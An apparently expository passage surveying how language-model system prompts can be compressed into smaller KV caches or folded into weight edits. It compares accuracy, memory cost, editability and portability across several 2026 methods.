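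Zweiger, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Fast KV Compaction via Attention Matching*, avoid gradient descent. They record query vectors while the model repeats or discusses the text, and then look for a few keys k′, values v′ and biases β that have the same effect on those queries. Leaving out the scaling by √dₖ, the conditions for each query q are

Σ exp(q·k′ⱼ + βⱼ) v′ⱼ / Σ exp(q·k′ⱼ + βⱼ) ≈ Σ exp(q·kⱼ) vⱼ / Σ exp(q·kⱼ)

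Σ exp(q·k′ⱼ + βⱼ) ≈ Σ exp(q·kⱼ)

The first condition ensures that a head attending only to the prompt gives the same output as before. The second preserves the prompt's share of attention when a user's message follows. Without the biases, 60 keys would usually receive far less attention in total than the 3,000 they replace. A positive bias makes one key count as several copies. Zweiger and colleagues keep a subset of the original keys and find the biases and values by least squares, which takes seconds or minutes. *Folding Attention Biases into Keys Makes Compacted KV Caches Run on Standard Kernels* (2026) builds the biases into the keys, so standard attention software can use the compacted cache.

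These are F1 scores for Llama 3.1 8B on questions about research papers, with the gap recovered in brackets:

| Size kept | Attention matching | Text summary |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.105 (0%) | 0.105 (0%) |
| 1% | 0.317 (60%) | – |
| 2% | 0.387 (80%) | – |
| 5% | 0.436 (94%) | 0.253 (42%) |
| 10% | 0.452 (99%) | 0.280 (50%) |
| Everything | 0.456 (100%) | 0.456 (100%) |

Attention matching chooses which keys to keep before it adjusts their values. If two entries hold the same information, it may therefore remove both, even though one is needed. *The KV-Surgeon* (Wagner, Roux et al., 2026) instead removes entries in small batches and adjusts the remaining ones after each removal. In Qwen3 4B, leaving out these adjustments lowered accuracy from 66.9% to 63.9%. With a cache 50 times smaller, Llama 3.1 8B answered 62.3% of questions about long stories correctly, compared with 62.7% with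 the full cache. On questions about patient records, accuracy fell much more, from 73.0% to 62.1%.

Raw accuracy can make a compressed cache look better than it is. Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert (2026), in *Cartridges at Scale*, found that Qwen3 8B answered 43.6% of the questions about the stories correctly without seeing them. They trained one cache per document, and their scores give these shares of the gap recovered:

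| Documents | 10 times smaller | 100 times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers | 93% | 90% |
| Stories | 87% | 84% |
| Patient records | 85% | 80% |
| Financial reports | 75% | 31% |

The financial reports averaged only about 1,000 tokens, so their smallest caches had about ten positions. But short technical notes lost almost nothing at the same compression ratio, which suggests that tables of figures are especially hard to compress.

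Caches can also interfere with each other. Hardalov and colleagues trained a separate cache for each of 20 patients. The model scored 73.6% with only the right cache loaded and 26.0% with all 20, where guessing would score 20%. Training the caches together raised the score with all 20 loaded to 77.8%. Eyuboglu and colleagues had combined separately trained caches successfully, but only in pairs, and they measured the probability of the right answers instead of accuracy.

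Most of these tests use questions about the contents of documents, but a system prompt consists largely of rules that should apply without anyone asking about them. A compressed cache, like a BE token, could lose a rarely used rule without lowering the scores.

### Writing a prompt into the weights

An instruction can also become a change to the model's weights. Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, start from an exact result for one transformer block. Let a be the input that the feedforward network receives for some token without the instruction, and a + δ the input with it. If W is the network's first matrix, the following change to W has the same effect as the instruction:

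(W + Wδaᵀ / ‖a‖²) a = Wa + Wδ = W(a + δ)

This works because aᵀa = ‖a‖². The vector a + δ also passes directly into the residual stream, so the block needs δ added to its output bias. With both changes, its output for this token is exactly what it would be with the instruction.

The result is an algebraic identity, so it doesn't show that the model stores instructions this way. It also saves no work by itself, because a and δ differ for every token, and computing δ requires running the model with the instruction. Mazzawi and colleagues therefore look for one change that works approximately for all tokens. They average the δ vectors for the bias, and for the weights they choose the matrix M that minimises

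Σ ‖Maᵢ − Wδᵢ‖²

If an instruction has a strong effect at a colon and almost none at the next word, the average adds the same medium-sized vector at both. The matrix M can restore such differences only as far as they depend linearly on a. This limitation matters because an instruction's effect varies widely from token to token, as Heyman and Vandeputte found.

In Gemma 3 1B, the results depended strongly on the task:

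| Task | With the instruction | With changed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Add or multiply numbers | 100% | 100% |
| Spanish to English | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| French to English | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Capital to country | 80.0% | 67.2% |
| Country to capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| First item of a list | 83.3% | 31.7% |

The weight changes come from a few completed examples, ten for arithmetic, so some of the task information may come from the examples and not the instruction. Picking the first item may be hard because the model has to move information between positions, while the edited feedforward layers process each position separately. The method could also add new facts. With a made-up dictionary of 32 entries stored in the weights, the model retrieved 91% of them, but accuracy fell when the question took a different form from those used to compute the change.

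Changing the weights can also affect unrelated requests. When Eyuboglu and colleagues stored a textbook in about 1 GB of LoRA weights, the model's accuracy on MMLU exam questions was 45.3%, compared with 54.7% for the smallest LoRA version. With a trained cache of similar size, accuracy was 54.3%.

### What a 3,000-token prompt costs

The KV cache of Llama 3.1 8B holds 65,536 numbers per token. At 16 bits, or two bytes per number, one token takes up

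65,536 × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes ≈ 131 kB

| Form of the prompt | Positions | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 3,000 | 393 MB |
| 10 times smaller | 300 | 39 MB |
| 50 times smaller | 60 | 7.9 MB |
| One vector | 1 | 0.13 MB |

Ordinary prefix caching also avoids processing the prompt again, without compressing it. The server keeps the full cache and reuses it for every request that begins with the same text. This leaves the answers unchanged and requires no training or fitting. If all users share one prompt, the 393 MB cache is small compared with the roughly 16 GB of model weights.

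Compression therefore helps mainly when a server handles many different prompts, and Mu and colleagues also note that storing them takes a growing amount of memory. A hundred prompts of this length would need 39 GB uncompressed and 0.8 GB at 50-fold compression. The server could also move idle caches to cheaper memory. Gou's survey *From Long Context to Selective Memory* (2026) distinguishes recalling a stored cache, which mostly involves moving data, from retrieving text that the model has to process again.

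A smaller cache can also speed up the answer, because the model reads the cache for every token it writes. If the model reads a separate copy of the prompt's cache for each of 64 requests, it reads about 25 GB of cache and 16 GB of weights to write one token per request. Compressing the cache 50-fold would reduce the 25 GB to 0.5 GB. If the requests share a prompt, software that reads its cache once for all of them would avoid much of this reading without compression.

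When weight changes encode a prompt, the model needs no cache for it, but each prompt needs its own version of the edited layers. Storing a complete second model would take about 16 GB, far more than the full cache.

### Reading, editing and moving the prompt

Text takes by far the least storage, about 12 kB for 3,000 tokens, and anyone can read it or change a single word. To change a price in a compressed prompt, a company would normally edit the original text and compress it again. Hardalov and colleagues object to storing a whole document collection in one trained cache for this reason, since changing one document means re-encoding the entire cache. Gou points out that deleting information is also harder, because the operator has to track every representation derived from the original.

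Reader models can turn activations back into lists of instructions, but not reliably enough to check a rule word for word. Ye and colleagues measured how well a newly trained decoder could rebuild text from vectors at four-fold compression. The cross-entropy per token was 0.64 for ComprExIT and 4.29 for ICAE, or typical probabilities of about 53% and 1% for the correct token. A compressed prompt may therefore work well for answering questions and still be nearly unreadable, even to a decoder trained to rebuild it.

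Text summaries also work with any language model, which Wagner and colleagues mention as an advantage over compressed caches. Gou describes precomputed caches as tied to the model version. Models from the same family can also have incompatible caches. Zweiger and colleagues report that the cache holds 73,728 numbers per token for Qwen3 4B and 96,256 for Qwen3 235B, so one model can't load the other's cache. A representation may not transfer even when the sizes match, as Davidson and colleagues found with some of the instruction vectors they moved from post-trained models to base models.
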